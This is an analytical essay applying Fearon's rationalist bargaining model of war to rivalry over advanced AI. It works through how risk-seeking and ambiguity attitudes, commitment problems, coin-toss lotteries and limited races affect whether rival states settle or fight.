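# Risk-seeking and ambiguity attitudes as reasons to gamble on advanced AI rather than settle

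## Why states with the same beliefs should be able to avoid a fight

Political scientists who use the bargaining model of war treat armed conflict as a failed negotiation. They ask why two states that want the same thing, and could each try to take it by force, don't agree to divide it and avoid the harm that fighting would do to both. The same question now arises over advanced artificial intelligence (AI). This includes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or outdo people at most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence, which *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". The United States and China lead the field, and some American politicians and executives already describe the rivalry as a race that one country will win. A state that expects the winner to take everything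 may consider attacking its rival's programme, or racing without restraint, instead of agreeing to share. Whether that could be a reasonable choice for two states that agree on the facts depends on their attitudes to risk and to unknown odds.

### The deal that beats a costly fight

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, addresses why states fight wars even though wars are destructive. Fearon argued that whatever a war ends up deciding, both states would have done better to write the same result into a treaty and avoid the destruction. A leader can expect to gain from a war and still expect to gain more from a deal. An explanation of war therefore has to show what kept the two states from finding an agreement that both preferred to fighting. Many historians explain wars by saying that leaders weighed the losses against the prize and judged the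 gamble worthwhile, but this doesn't show why they failed to reach such an agreement. Fearon rejected on the same ground the familiar answer that wars occur because no world government exists to forbid them. The lack of a world government explains why a state can attack, but not why it would choose war over a less destructive way of settling a dispute.

Fearon's model has two states, A and B, and something to divide. A's share is x, a number between 0 and 1, and B gets 1 − x. Fearon suggests thinking of x as the proportion of the territory between them that A controls. If they fight, A wins with probability p, and the winner takes everything. Whoever wins, fighting costs A an amount cA and B an amount cB, both greater than zero. Suppose for now that both states are risk-neutral, which means that they value a gamble at its average outcome. War is then worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − cA to A, or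 p − cA, and 1 − p − cB to B.

A prefers a settlement to war when its share, x, is greater than p − cA, its chance of winning minus its cost of fighting. B prefers a settlement when 1 − x is greater than 1 − p − cB, or equivalently when x is less than p + cB. Both states therefore prefer any division between p − cA and p + cB to fighting, and these divisions make up the bargaining range. The range always includes x = p, which gives A its expected winnings without a war. If A grows stronger, the range shifts but does not close. With costs of 0.2 on each side, it runs from 0.3 to 0.7 at even odds, and from 0.5 to 0.9 when A has a 70 per cent chance of winning.

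In Fearon's illustration, two players can keep $100 if they agree on how to split it. Otherwise, each can pay $20 to fight for it at even odds. Fighting is worth 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $0 − $20 = $30 to each of them, so neither will accept less than $30, and any split from $31/$69 to $69/$31 leaves both better off than a fight. By agreeing, they in effect share the $40 they would have spent on fighting.

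The costs of war in the model are relative to the prize, which matters a good deal for AI. A cost of cA = 0.2 means that a war hurts A as much as losing a fifth of everything in dispute. If the prize became ten times as valuable while the destruction stayed the same, each state's cost would fall from 0.2 to 0.02, and at even odds the bargaining range would shrink from 0.3–0.7 to 0.48–0.52. Very high stakes therefore leave the two states some room to bargain, but little room for error.

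### What the result assumes

Fearon lists three assumptions and thinks none of them especially strong. One is that there is a single true probability that A would win, and that both states know this. They need not start with the same estimate of it, and a large enough disagreement can keep them from seeing the bargaining range. If each player in the $100 game feels sure of winning, each values a fight at $80, and no division of $100 gives both of them that much. But Fearon agrees with the game theorist John Harsanyi that two rational parties with the same information should arrive at the same estimate. If they disagree, one of them knows something the other does not, or at least one has reasoned badly. States have common beliefs when they assign the same probabilities and know that they do.

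He also assumes that each state is either risk-neutral or risk-averse. A risk-averse state would rather have half of the prize for certain than an even chance of all or nothing, and this makes peace easier. If the whole prize is worth 1 and nothing is worth 0, a share x is worth at least x to a risk-averse state, because each extra slice adds less value than the one before. The value of war is still p − cA, so the state accepts every deal that a risk-neutral state would accept, and usually some worse ones. Suppose that both players value a share at its square root, so that a quarter of the money is worth half as much to them as all of it. They would then prefer any split between $25/$75 and $75/$25 to an even chance at the whole $100, even if the fight were free.

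A state's attitude to risk is defined only relative to the quantity used to measure each side's share of the stakes. A government might be risk-averse about territory but not about computing power, or about computing power but not about the control it provides. Fearon defends the assumption that states are not risk-seeking by arguing that leaders normally want to keep their territory and their office, and he compares a risk-seeking leader to a compulsive gambler.

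The remaining assumption is that the states can divide the prize as finely as they need to. Some prizes seem indivisible, such as the Spanish throne. France and Prussia went to war in 1870 after a quarrel over which prince should take it. Fearon gives such cases little weight because states can pay each other, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana and Alaska, trade concessions on different issues, or, as a last resort, draw lots. When they do none of these, he suspects the obstacle is domestic politics more than the nature of the prize.

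### Two ways to miss the deal

Wars still happen, and Fearon thinks rational states can miss an available deal in essentially two ways. First, they may have private information and a reason to misrepresent it. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff, who had much better intelligence, gave Japan about an even chance if it attacked at once. If the Russians had known what he knew, they might have offered more in the talks over Korea and Manchuria. But the Japanese could not convince them just by saying their army was good, since any government would say that, and explaining how they meant to win would have ruined the plan.

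In a commitment problem, both states prefer a deal to a fight, but the deal fails because one of them would later gain by breaking it. This can happen even when neither state lacks information. Preventive war is the main example. Suppose two states divide a prize afresh every year, and each values next year's gains at nine tenths of this year's, so that holding the whole prize for ever is worth 10. A war settles ownership for good and leaves each side 2 worse off. State A has a 30 per cent chance of winning a war this year and, because it is growing, a 70 per cent chance from next year on.

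A permanent 30/70 split would be worth 3 to A and 7 to B. War this year would be worth 1 to A and 5 to B, so both prefer the split. Next year, however, A will be able to demand 90 per cent, because fighting would then be worth only 1 to B (0.3 × 10 − 2), the same as a tenth of the prize for ever. Even if A hands over everything this year to keep the peace, B gets 1 now and 0.9 from all the years after, or 1.9 in total, compared with 5 from attacking at once. In Fearon's notation, with δ for the weight on next year's gains, p1 and p2 for A's chances now and later, and cB for B's cost of war, B attacks whenever δp2 − p1 > cB(1 − δ)². He stresses that B attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once A is strong, even if it has no fear of an invasion.

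A large advantage to striking first can also leave no deal that both states prefer to attacking. Suppose whichever state attacks first has a 75 per cent chance of winning, and each side loses the equivalent of 20 per cent of the prize by fighting. Each then needs more than 55 per cent of the prize to hold back, and no division gives both that much. Fearon doubts that the advantage has often been so large. He thinks it more likely that first-strike advantages narrow the range of workable deals and so make other obstacles to agreement worse.

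### From territory to advanced AI

Computing power would be the easiest thing for two AI powers to divide. Miles Brundage, in his chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), points out that frontier AI depends on large computing clusters that outsiders can identify and track, and that a handful of companies supply the chips. A settlement might fix each side's share of those chips, limit what each side trains on them, or commit both to a pause. Brundage adds that counting chips reveals little about how their owners use them, and that better algorithms get more out of the same hardware. Governments presumably want chips ultimately for control over what rivals can do to them and over the AI systems themselves, and half of the chips need not bring half of that control.

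Strategists worry most about the possibility of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in capability large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses a strict definition, in which the holder can also keep that position indefinitely. In the model, such an advantage would make the winner's share 1 and the loser's share 0.

A decisive advantage may not be attainable. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, observe that superintelligence would have to undermine a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation. Fearon, in a chapter of the Perry World House volume, thinks this is unlikely. To disarm a well-prepared nuclear state, an attacker would need thousands of uncertain steps to go right in an operation it could never rehearse, and the target could use decoys or hide weapons in new places. Goldstein and Salib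 (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, are less sure, but they argue that if deterrence holds, a United States that lost the race could still defend its own territory, though it could no longer police the globe. The loser's share would then be well above zero. But a government will act on what it believes the technology could do, and Patell and Guest expect that fear of such an advantage could tempt a rival into preventive war even if the advantage is technically impossible.

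A fight here means war, armed attack or sabotage, from a covert cyberattack on a data centre to a missile strike on one. Hendrycks and colleagues base a scheme of deterrence on the threat of such sabotage. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) give several reasons to doubt that a state would launch a preventive attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not fully succeed, and both of the leading countries have nuclear weapons. Still, they think a government might accept a risk of nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if it could see a rival's AI improving itself at a runaway pace.

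A race is unrestrained competition to build advanced AI first, without an attack on the rival. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, trace it to the expectation that whoever comes first will gain an overwhelming and lasting lead. A race need not destroy anything, but like a war it is a gamble, and a wasteful one if haste raises the chance that the builders lose control of what they build. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models the choice simply, with an agreement worth 1 to each side, winning worth some multiple of that, and a catastrophe worth 0 to both. If winning is worth 2, losing is worth 0, the odds are even, and a race ends in catastrophe one time in ten, then racing is worth 0.9 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.9 to each side, which is less than the agreement. The risk of catastrophe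 lowers the value of racing, as the costs of war lower the value of fighting in Fearon's model.

The comparison with war is limited because waiting does not lower the risk of global catastrophe in an AGI race, according to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025). By contrast, a state that refrains from a nuclear first strike against a rival that can retaliate keeps the peace.

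Both of Fearon's explanations apply fairly well to AI. Rendall and colleagues note that AI, unlike aircraft or missiles, is hard to count, so two governments could easily disagree about who is ahead. The commitment problem looks even harder to solve. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models one situation in which both states prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race, but each fears pausing while the other continues. Patell and Guest consider a possible US promise not to use a decisive advantage to threaten other countries' survival. The penalty for breaking it would have to exceed everything an aggressive government could gain by dominating its rivals, and the leaders who made the promise might be out of office by the time it had to be kept. The growing state in the preventive war example faces the same problem, but here the jump in power is much bigger.

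### Risk and ambiguity

Two states can agree on the odds without knowing them well. If a box holds fifty red balls and fifty black ones, a bet on drawing red is risky, but the probability is known. If a second box holds a hundred red and black balls in an undisclosed mixture, two people may know exactly the same things about it and still have no good reason to name one probability over another. Economists call this ambiguity, meaning that the odds are uncertain as well as the outcome.

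Much of what a government would want to know about advanced AI resembles the second box. Fearon argues that military forecasts in general have this problem because there are no real test data to base an estimate on, and he doubts that even a very capable AI could estimate a disarming strike's chance of success. His 1995 model has one true probability of victory, p. Under ambiguity, a true p may well exist, but the states can only narrow it to a range, such as 0.3 to 0.7. The estimates that a decision maker regards as possible form a set of priors, and two states have common beliefs in this wider sense when they share the same set and know that they do. They can still react to it differently, with one focusing on the worst estimate in the set and the other on the best. Neither habit follows from a liking for gambles with known odds, since a person can enjoy betting on a coin toss and still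 refuse to bet on the second box.

When private information or a commitment problem leads to war, a deal that both states prefer to fighting exists, but they fail to find it or cannot trust it to last. Attitudes to risk and ambiguity could cause a war by themselves only if they left no such deal. Suppose A and B have no secrets from each other, would keep any bargain they signed, and agree on the odds or on how little anyone knows about them. Could their attitudes alone still make a fight rational?

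## How a taste for risk can remove every acceptable division

A state that likes gambling will give up a chance of taking everything only for a share larger than its average winnings from the gamble. If both states have this preference, the shares they insist on can add up to more than the whole prize, even if neither has private information, doubts that the other will keep its word, or disputes the odds.

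### The smallest share a state will accept

Unlike a risk-averse state, a risk-acceptant state values each extra slice of the prize more than the one before, so it prefers a gamble to receiving the gamble's average outcome for certain. *Risk Aversion in International Relations Theory* (O'Neill, 1998) illustrates the difference with a graph of value against the amount received, which bulges upwards for a risk-averse state and sags for a risk-acceptant one.

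The lecture notes *War and Power* model a state's taste for risk by valuing a share x of the prize at u(x) = x^r. Winning the whole prize is worth 1 and winning none of it is worth 0, whatever the value of r. A state is risk-averse if r is below 1, risk-neutral if r equals 1 and risk-acceptant if r is above 1. At r = 2, half of the prize is worth 0.5² = 0.25, so the state would give up a guaranteed half for any chance above one in four of winning the whole.

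A war still ends with everything or nothing, so fighting is worth p − c, the chance of winning minus the cost, as before. But a share s of the prize is now worth s^r, so the smallest share a state will accept instead of fighting is s = (p − c)^(1/r). If the odds are even and a fight costs each side 0.1, fighting is worth 0.4. A risk-neutral state then needs 0.40 of the prize, a risk-averse state with r = 0.5 needs only 0.16, and a risk-acceptant state with r = 2 needs about 0.63.

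A fixed division can satisfy both states only if their smallest acceptable shares add up to 1 or less. Two risk-neutral states need 0.80 between them, which leaves 0.20 to bargain over. Two states with r = 2 need about 1.26, so no fixed division works, though an agreed lottery might. Fearon's proof that a bargaining range always exists requires each state to value a share equal to its chance of winning at no less than that chance, so half the prize must be worth at least 0.5. The proof fails for a state with r = 2, which values half the prize at 0.25 and a fight at 0.4.

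A decision to fight doesn't by itself reveal a taste for risk. Under the same odds and costs, even the state with r = 0.5 would go to war if its rival offered it only a tenth of the prize. O'Neill complains that scholars often label leaders risk-acceptant because they chose an uncertain course, especially if it went badly. They cite Kennedy's failed invasion at the Bay of Pigs, for example, but not his blockade of Cuba during the missile crisis. O'Neill also describes an exam question in which a risk-averse person can have either an outcome with a utility of 100 for certain or a gamble with an expected utility of 100. Most students answer that the person prefers the certain outcome, but the person is indifferent, because the utilities already include the dislike of risk.

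### How strong the taste has to be

For two identical states with even odds, the test is whether half of the prize is worth less than a fight. If it is, an equal split satisfies neither state, and any other split gives one of them even less. Half of the prize is worth 2^(−r), so the bargaining range is empty when 2^(−r) is less than 0.5 − c, or equivalently when

c < 0.5 − 2^(−r).

With a cost of 0.1 on each side, the range of acceptable divisions disappears once r passes about 1.32. At that value, each state is indifferent between receiving half the prize for certain and a costless 40 per cent chance of all of it. At this cost, two identical states with even odds have no acceptable division if each values half the prize at less than 0.4, whatever the shape of the curve, so the formula x^r is only a convenience.

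| Taste for risk (r) | Value of half the prize | Smallest acceptable share at a cost of 0.1 | Range is empty if each side's cost is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.16 | never empty |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | never empty |
| 1.5 | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.74 | 0.38 |

Higher stakes lower the threshold because the cost of a fight is then smaller relative to the prize. If fighting costs each side 0.2, r has to exceed about 1.74 before no division is acceptable to both sides, but if it costs 0.02, r has to exceed only about 1.06. A government that expected advanced AI to settle who runs the world might therefore need only a slight liking for gambles to refuse every division. But if a war is so ruinous that it costs each side 0.5 or more, fighting is worth nothing or less at even odds, and no value of r makes it attractive.

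The odds of winning also matter. With r = 2 and costs of 0.1, a division is possible only if one side has roughly an 89 per cent or greater chance of winning, because the weaker state then expects so little from fighting that it will accept a very small share. The combined demands are largest when the rivals are evenly matched. *Partial Information and the Puzzle of War*, from the same lecture course, gives an example in which one state has a 40 per cent chance of winning and each side pays 0.2. At r = 1.5 the two can still settle, since the weaker state needs a share of about 0.34 and the stronger about 0.54. At r = 2 they need about 0.45 and 0.63, which add up to more than the whole.

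Fearon measures the costs of war in units of utility, which complicates the comparison between states with different tastes for risk. A cost of 0.1 is a tenth of the difference in value between total defeat and total victory, which for a risk-acceptant state differs from a tenth of the territory. Suppose instead that fighting destroys a fifth of the prize and the winner takes what remains. A fight is then worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 to a risk-neutral state, as before. It is worth 0.5 × 0.8² = 0.32 to a state with r = 2, which therefore needs about 0.57 of the prize to stay at peace. Two such states still cannot agree. No division is acceptable to both once r exceeds about 1.47, compared with 1.32 under Fearon's measure, so ruling out a settlement takes a somewhat stronger taste for risk.

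### When only one state likes risk

Suppose that state A has r = 2, the odds are even and each side would again lose 0.1 by fighting. If B is risk-neutral, A needs 0.63 to settle and B needs 0.40. These add up to 1.03, just over the 1 available, so no division is acceptable to both. If each side would lose 0.12 instead, a narrow set of acceptable divisions would reappear. One risk-acceptant state can therefore be enough to prevent a settlement, but only if its taste for gambling is strong or the losses from fighting are small.

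A deal can still exist if B is risk-averse. With r = 0.5, B needs only 0.16, and the two demands add up to 0.79. Any division that gives A between 63 and 84 per cent of the prize leaves both better off than a fight. B would keep between 16 and 37 per cent, even though it would win a war half of the time, whereas each of two risk-neutral states would keep between 40 and 60. B still gains by agreeing, since even 20 per cent of the prize is worth 0.45 to it and a fight is worth 0.4. B can also be much less risk-averse than this. An r of 0.9 is low enough for a deal to exist, although B would then keep only about 36 or 37 per cent.

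Kugler and Zagare (1990), in *The Long-Term Stability of Deterrence*, reach a similar conclusion about two equally powerful states. If a risk-acceptant state dislikes the existing order and its rival is risk-averse, the risk-acceptant state issues a challenge and its rival gives in. Two risk-averse states leave the existing order in place, and so does a risk-acceptant state that is content with it.

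Because a reputation for recklessness is useful, an ordinary state has a reason to pretend that it likes gambling. B may think the state is bluffing, refuse its demands and end up at war. Such a war would result from a failure of information, not from the lack of an acceptable deal.

A risk-seeking state is also harder to satisfy when the concession itself makes it stronger. Fearon gives the example of Finland, which in 1939 refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns feared that he would use the gain to press for more, and the Winter War followed. Computing power could create the same problem. If B handed A most of the chips, A would be more likely to win a later fight, so it would demand more to stay at peace. Fearon notes that this problem leads to war only under restrictive conditions. If the states can transfer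 the asset in small enough pieces, they can adjust the balance gradually, but a single concession that causes a jump in power may be impossible to make safely. Where a deal fails for this reason, A's taste for risk has increased what it demands, but the cause of the war is a commitment problem.

### Risk in earlier theories of war

Political scientists were including risk attitudes in their models of war well before Fearon's article. Much of that work began with Bruce Bueno de Mesquita's book *The War Trap* (1981), which treats deciding to start a war as an attempt to maximise expected utility. On this account, war can be rational when both sides expect more from fighting than from staying at peace. In *The War Trap Revisited* (1985), Bueno de Mesquita made risk attitudes integral to the theory by allowing the utility curves to be concave or convex.

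In Fearon's setting, two risk-neutral states with common beliefs can never both prefer war to the existing division of the prize, because whatever A expects to gain by fighting, B expects to lose. But two risk-seeking states with r = 2, a cost of 0.1 and half of the prize each would both rather fight. No other division could then satisfy them both, because giving one state more would leave the other with less. Fearon regards mutual willingness to fight as an incomplete explanation in the ordinary case, but here it would be enough to explain why no fixed settlement was available.

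But some of this literature treats a taste for risk as a mistake about power. Following Bueno de Mesquita, Kugler and Zagare assume that a risk-acceptant leader exaggerates his own strength, a risk-averse leader exaggerates his opponent's, and only a risk-neutral leader sees the balance accurately. In their model, a risk-acceptant leader challenges an equally strong rival because he expects it to back down. If the rival is risk-neutral, it resists and they go to war. The two sides disagree about their relative strength, so this war doesn't show that a taste for risk is enough to cause war on its own.

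A taste for risk and overconfidence can lead states to make the same demand. With a cost of 0.1, a state with r = 2 insists on 63 per cent of the prize at even odds. A risk-neutral state that wrongly put its chance of winning at 73 per cent would insist on the same share. Good intelligence about the rival's forces might persuade the second state to settle, but it would not change the first state's demand.

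Bueno de Mesquita also had to measure risk attitudes to test the theory, and O'Neill argues that his methods fail. In the original version, a leader faces defeat, peace or victory, and the analyst spaces these outcomes equally along a line. If a leader values defeat at 0, peace at 0.6 and victory at 1, the leader counts as risk-averse, because peace is worth more than the midpoint of 0.5. If the analyst instead splits defeat into three grades, from bad to indecisive, there are five outcomes and the middle one is an indecisive defeat. A leader who values that at 0.3 now counts as risk-acceptant, though their preferences haven't changed. O'Neill objects that the equal spacing is arbitrary, because no real distance separates defeat from peace or peace from victory.

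The 1985 version infers risk attitudes from how exposed a state's policies leave it. Bueno de Mesquita added up what other countries would expect to gain by attacking the state, and compared the total with the lowest and highest totals that other policies would have produced. A state whose total is close to the lowest counts as risk-averse. O'Neill replies that a state may have a low total by luck, because the policy it wanted for other reasons happened to be safe. *War and Expected-Utility Theory* argues more broadly that the theory in *The War Trap* doesn't follow from its assumptions, and that the book's statistical tests fit a rival theory better. These criticisms weaken the evidence about which states like risk, but they don't affect the arithmetic of the bargaining range.

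James Morrow's work came closer to Fearon's question. His *A Continuous-Outcome Expected Utility Theory of War* (1985) extended Bueno de Mesquita's theory to a continuous range of outcomes, and Fearon credits it with introducing the idea of a bargaining range. In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* (1992), Kim and Morrow studied a rising state that can challenge a declining one, which must then fight or submit. They found that, for typical values of the variables, the rising state is more willing to fight when it is more risk-acceptant, when it is less satisfied with what it has, when war costs less and when its power is growing more slowly.

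A taste for risk has a less certain effect on the declining state. *War and Power* reworks the model with a different utility curve for that state, and a greater taste for risk then makes it hold out longer before submitting, up to an r of about 1.41. With Kim and Morrow's own curve, a greater taste for risk makes it submit sooner once r passes about 0.71. Both curves reasonably describe a state that likes gambling, so the model doesn't determine the direction of the effect.

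Kim and Morrow also add up the value each state gets from its position at every moment. O'Neill criticises a later model of Morrow's for a similar step. A risk-averse person would prefer a separate coin toss for $10 on each of four days to a single toss that decides whether they get $10 on all four days or nothing, but adding up the daily values makes the two options equal. The method therefore leaves out how someone feels about staking everything on a single event, the feeling that matters most in an all-or-nothing war. Kim and Morrow's model also omits most of the divisions the two states could have negotiated. It helps explain when a challenge becomes attractive, but it doesn't establish that no acceptable settlement existed.

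### The compulsive gambler and the final contest

Fearon likened risk-acceptant leaders to compulsive gamblers because they would accept a series of gambles that could be expected to end with the loss of the state and the regime. He doubted that many leaders have had such preferences, though he allowed that Hitler might be an exception.

Suppose a state with r = 2 holds 1/32 of the world's territory and can repeatedly stake all of it on a 40 per cent chance of doubling it. Five wins in a row would give it the whole world, but the chance of that is 0.4^5, or about 1 per cent, and a single defeat would destroy it. The state would still accept the gamble at every step, because it values its present territory at (1/32)², or about 0.001, and a 1 per cent chance of the whole world at 0.01. States that behaved like this would soon disappear, which is a good reason to expect few of them.

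This reason depends on repetition. If the winner of a contest over advanced AI gained a decisive strategic advantage and kept it, there would be no series of gambles to ruin a risk-acceptant state. The state would fight only once, and at even odds it would have a 50% chance of winning. If it won, it would never have to stake its winnings again, so its rival could not count on it losing eventually.

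The governments that reach such a contest will have survived earlier wars and crises, and habitual gamblers should have been less likely to do so. It is unclear how much reassurance this gives, because leaders change far more often than states collapse, and a new leader may have faced few serious gambles or won the ones they faced. A government that is cautious about territory might also feel differently about control over AI. And some leaders may gamble only when every settlement on offer is bad for them. They would stop once they were winning, so they would not necessarily make the long series of bets that ruins compulsive gamblers.

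*On the Evolution of Attitudes towards Risk in Winner-Take-All Games* (Dekel and Scotchmer, 1999) describes a long-standing conjecture that contests with a single winner, such as patent races, lead to the survival of risk-takers and the extinction of the risk-averse. Suppose nine contestants each score 5 for certain, while a tenth has an even chance of scoring 8 or 0. The tenth averages only 4 but beats all the others half the time. Struggles for political office also have a single winner, so they might bring gamblers to power even while wars remove them. This is weak evidence about states, because the conjecture concerns who survives repeated contests with many entrants. A contestant may also take risks without liking them, simply because that is the best way to win.

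A contest over AI might also not be final. If the loser kept its nuclear weapons and its independence, it could try again, and the winner would have to defend its gains. Fearon's argument about repeated gambles would then still largely apply.

His other reason for doubting that leaders are risk-acceptant is that they normally want to keep what they have, which doesn't depend on gambles being repeated. A leader who already has a great deal may refuse to stake it on a coin toss even once, and knowing that a defeat would be permanent gives no obvious reason to become bolder.

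## Why states that like gambling could still avoid paying for a fight

Two states that refuse every division of the prize could still draw lots for the whole of it. If r = 2, the odds are even and war costs each side 0.1, for example, each state insists on about 63 per cent of the prize, so no division satisfies both. If they toss a coin for all of it, each has the same chance of winning as in a war, but neither bears the cost of fighting, so the toss is worth 0.5 to each of them and the war only 0.4. A liking for gambles therefore explains why they turn down half of the prize, but not why they would fight rather than toss a coin.

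### A lottery with the same odds

The argument works for any chance of victory and any attitude to risk. A peaceful lottery that A wins with probability p is worth p to A and 1 − p to B, which is what a war would be worth if fighting cost nothing. Choosing the lottery therefore saves each state its cost of fighting. The value of r makes no difference because it affects only how much a partial share is worth, and both the war and the lottery give everything to the winner.

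Both states prefer a range of lotteries to war, not only the one that matches the war's odds. A prefers any lottery that gives it a better chance than p − cA, and B prefers any that gives A a worse chance than p + cB. These are the limits of Fearon's bargaining range, applied to chances of getting the prize instead of shares of it. If the odds are even and fighting costs each state 0.1, both prefer any lottery that gives A between a 40 and a 60 per cent chance. If lotteries count as settlements and fighting costs both sides something, the bargaining range is never empty.

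*Ambiguity causes conflict*, an online essay on the causes of war, accepts that lotteries can settle a dispute over something indivisible. But it also claims that two states that care only about total victory will always fight if war would do them little enough harm. A lottery would work for these states too. Such a state sees no value in 99 per cent of the prize, but it would still prefer a lottery for the whole prize to a war with the same odds, because the war would do it at least some harm.

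Fearon allows for one exception, a state that enjoys fighting for its own sake. A leader who wants the glory of a battlefield victory would get little satisfaction from winning a coin toss. Such a leader has a taste for war rather than for risk, and might fight even if the outcome were certain. The argument also assumes that both states know the odds. A state drawn to unknown odds may turn down a fair draw.

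### From Mafia contracts to a general argument

Fearon proposed drawing lots to settle disputes over indivisible prizes, not as an answer to risk-acceptant states. He notes that Mafia dons apparently avoided internal wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts among families. He was less hopeful about states. He supposes that nobody thought of letting the rival candidates for the Spanish throne alternate, which would have broken too many conventions to be workable domestically. A government would presumably find it even harder to justify staking its country's future on a coin toss.

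Powell (2006) generalised the idea in *War as a Commitment Problem*. Suppose two states, A and B, dispute a territory they cannot divide. A war gives the territory to A with probability p and to B otherwise, and destroys a fraction d of its value. Fighting is worth p(1 − d) to A and (1 − p)(1 − d) to B, whereas an agreement to award the territory by lottery at the same odds is worth p to A and 1 − p to B. If A has a 60 per cent chance of winning and war destroys a fifth of the territory's value, the agreement is worth 0.60 to A instead of 0.48, and 0.40 to B instead of 0.32.

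The same reasoning applies to a long contest with many offers, threats and battles. Each state still begins with some overall chance of ending up with the prize and some expected loss from the contest. The two could instead agree to a lottery that gives each the same chance of winning, and avoid the losses. Powell credits Fearon with pointing out to him that this also holds for risk-acceptant states.

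Powell concludes that neither indivisible prizes nor risk-acceptant states explain war by themselves. There are still agreements that both sides prefer to fighting, but the states may be unable to commit to keeping them. He compares this to a contract dispute. Both parties will prefer arbitration to an expensive court case if their chances of winning are about the same either way and the arbitrator's decision is binding. If the loser can ignore the decision or go to court anyway, arbitration has little to offer.

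### Why the loser might refuse to pay

Suppose the coin lands in A's favour. B has promised to give up everything, but its army is as strong as it was before the toss. B gets nothing if it keeps its promise, but fighting gives it an even chance of the whole prize, and that chance is worth 0.4 after subtracting the 0.1 cost of war. B therefore fights, as A would have if it had lost. At this cost, the loser has a reason to accept defeat only if its chance of winning a war is below 10 per cent.

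A decisive war avoids this problem because, in Powell's basic model, it eliminates one state and leaves nobody to dispute the result. A state may accept the losses from fighting because it has no other way to get a lottery whose outcome is sure to be enforced.

States that don't like gambling can often keep a settlement without enforcement. If two risk-neutral states hold half of the prize each, each has 0.5 and would get 0.4 by fighting, so neither has to trust the other while the balance of power stays the same. With r = 2, half of the prize is worth only 0.25, and under any division at least one state would rather attack. Their taste for risk rules out every settlement they would keep without enforcement and leaves lotteries, which the loser will want to reject as soon as it knows the result. Spaniel, Bils and Judd (2020), in *Stall Wars*, make the same point about indivisible prizes,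 which states could allocate with a weighted coin toss if they could trust each other to honour it. Powell traces several other commitment problems to large, rapid shifts in power, but this one can arise even if neither side's strength changes.

The Mafia lotteries may have worked partly because there were many contracts. A family that lost one draw could hope to win the next, and one that refused to accept a loss risked exclusion from later draws. *Cosa Nostra Courts* (Thompson 2022) also describes a formal court system in the American Mafia that kept disputes from turning violent. Rival great powers have no such court, but they could imitate the repeated draws by dividing the prize into parts and tossing a coin for each.

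But repeated draws average out. If two states toss a coin separately for each half of the prize, each has a one in four chance of getting everything, a one in four chance of getting nothing, and an even chance of getting half. For a state with r = 2 that cares about its total share, this is worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.375, less than the 0.4 it expects from a war. More and smaller draws bring the result closer to the equal division that the state has refused. A single draw for everything is more attractive to a gambler, but it gives the loser the strongest reason to break its word.

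Victory can have lasting benefits that a coin toss lacks. McBride and Skaperdas (2009), in *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future*, point out that fighting may leave adversaries in very different positions than a settlement would. Open conflict then becomes more likely the more the adversaries value the future, and participants in the paper's laboratory experiment behaved this way.

Powell adds that peace can be expensive if each state has to keep paying for forces to deter the other. A state that eliminates its rival no longer has this expense. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union indefinitely would drive the United States either to war or into some form of dictatorship. A peaceful lottery that leaves both states armed also leaves them paying for deterrence, and if that costs more over the years than a war would, war may be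 the better gamble.

### How people use a coin toss

In experiments, the losers of a coin toss keep their word more often than this reasoning predicts. *Commitment Problems in Conflict Resolution* (Kimbrough, Rubin and colleagues, 2013) put 198 students into pairs that competed for a prize worth about a dollar in each of 30 rounds. A pair could accept the result of a coin toss, or both players could spend money to improve their chances in a contest. In theory, the contest was worth a quarter of the prize to each player, so anyone who lost the toss should have chosen the contest over getting nothing. Yet losers accepted the result 58 to 78 per cent of the time, depending on the version of the game.

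Acceptance was highest in the version where players had to pay a small fee to use the coin. But few pairs chose to pay, so players avoided the contest in only 20 per cent of rounds, compared with 41 and 54 per cent in the two versions without a fee. Each player also faced the same partner throughout and could hope to win the next toss. A state that expected its rival to gain permanent control of advanced AI would have no later chance to win.

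Rival states might turn down a lottery that would spare them a fight even if they could enforce the result. *Parity Promotes Peace* (Kimbrough, Sheremeta and Shields, 2014) reports a similar experiment in which the result of the coin toss was binding. When the players were almost equally strong, the toss was worth 50 to each of them, while the contest was worth 36 to the stronger player and 16 to the weaker. Both should always have chosen the toss, but they did so only 63 per cent of the time. When one player was much stronger, the contest was worth 64 to that player, more than a fair toss, and pairs used the toss 40 per cent of the time. A coin weighted 80 to 20 in favour of the stronger player would have been better for both. Rival states would likewise have to agree on odds that roughly matched their strength.

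### A limited race as a cheaper gamble

Rival governments might agree to a race for advanced AI with rules, though they are unlikely to toss a coin for control of it. A race is already a kind of lottery, because neither side knows who will come first. The rivals could agree to limit the computing power they use for training, hold back any system that fails a common safety test, guarantee the loser a minimum share of the benefits, and refrain from sabotaging each other.

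Suppose an unrestrained race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, a limited race has a 2% chance, and a catastrophe is worth 0 to both states. If the odds are even and the winner takes everything, the unrestrained race is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 to each state and the limited race is worth 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.49. A fight that leaves each state 0.1 worse off is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.40. The limited race is the best of these gambles for both states, whatever their attitude to risk.

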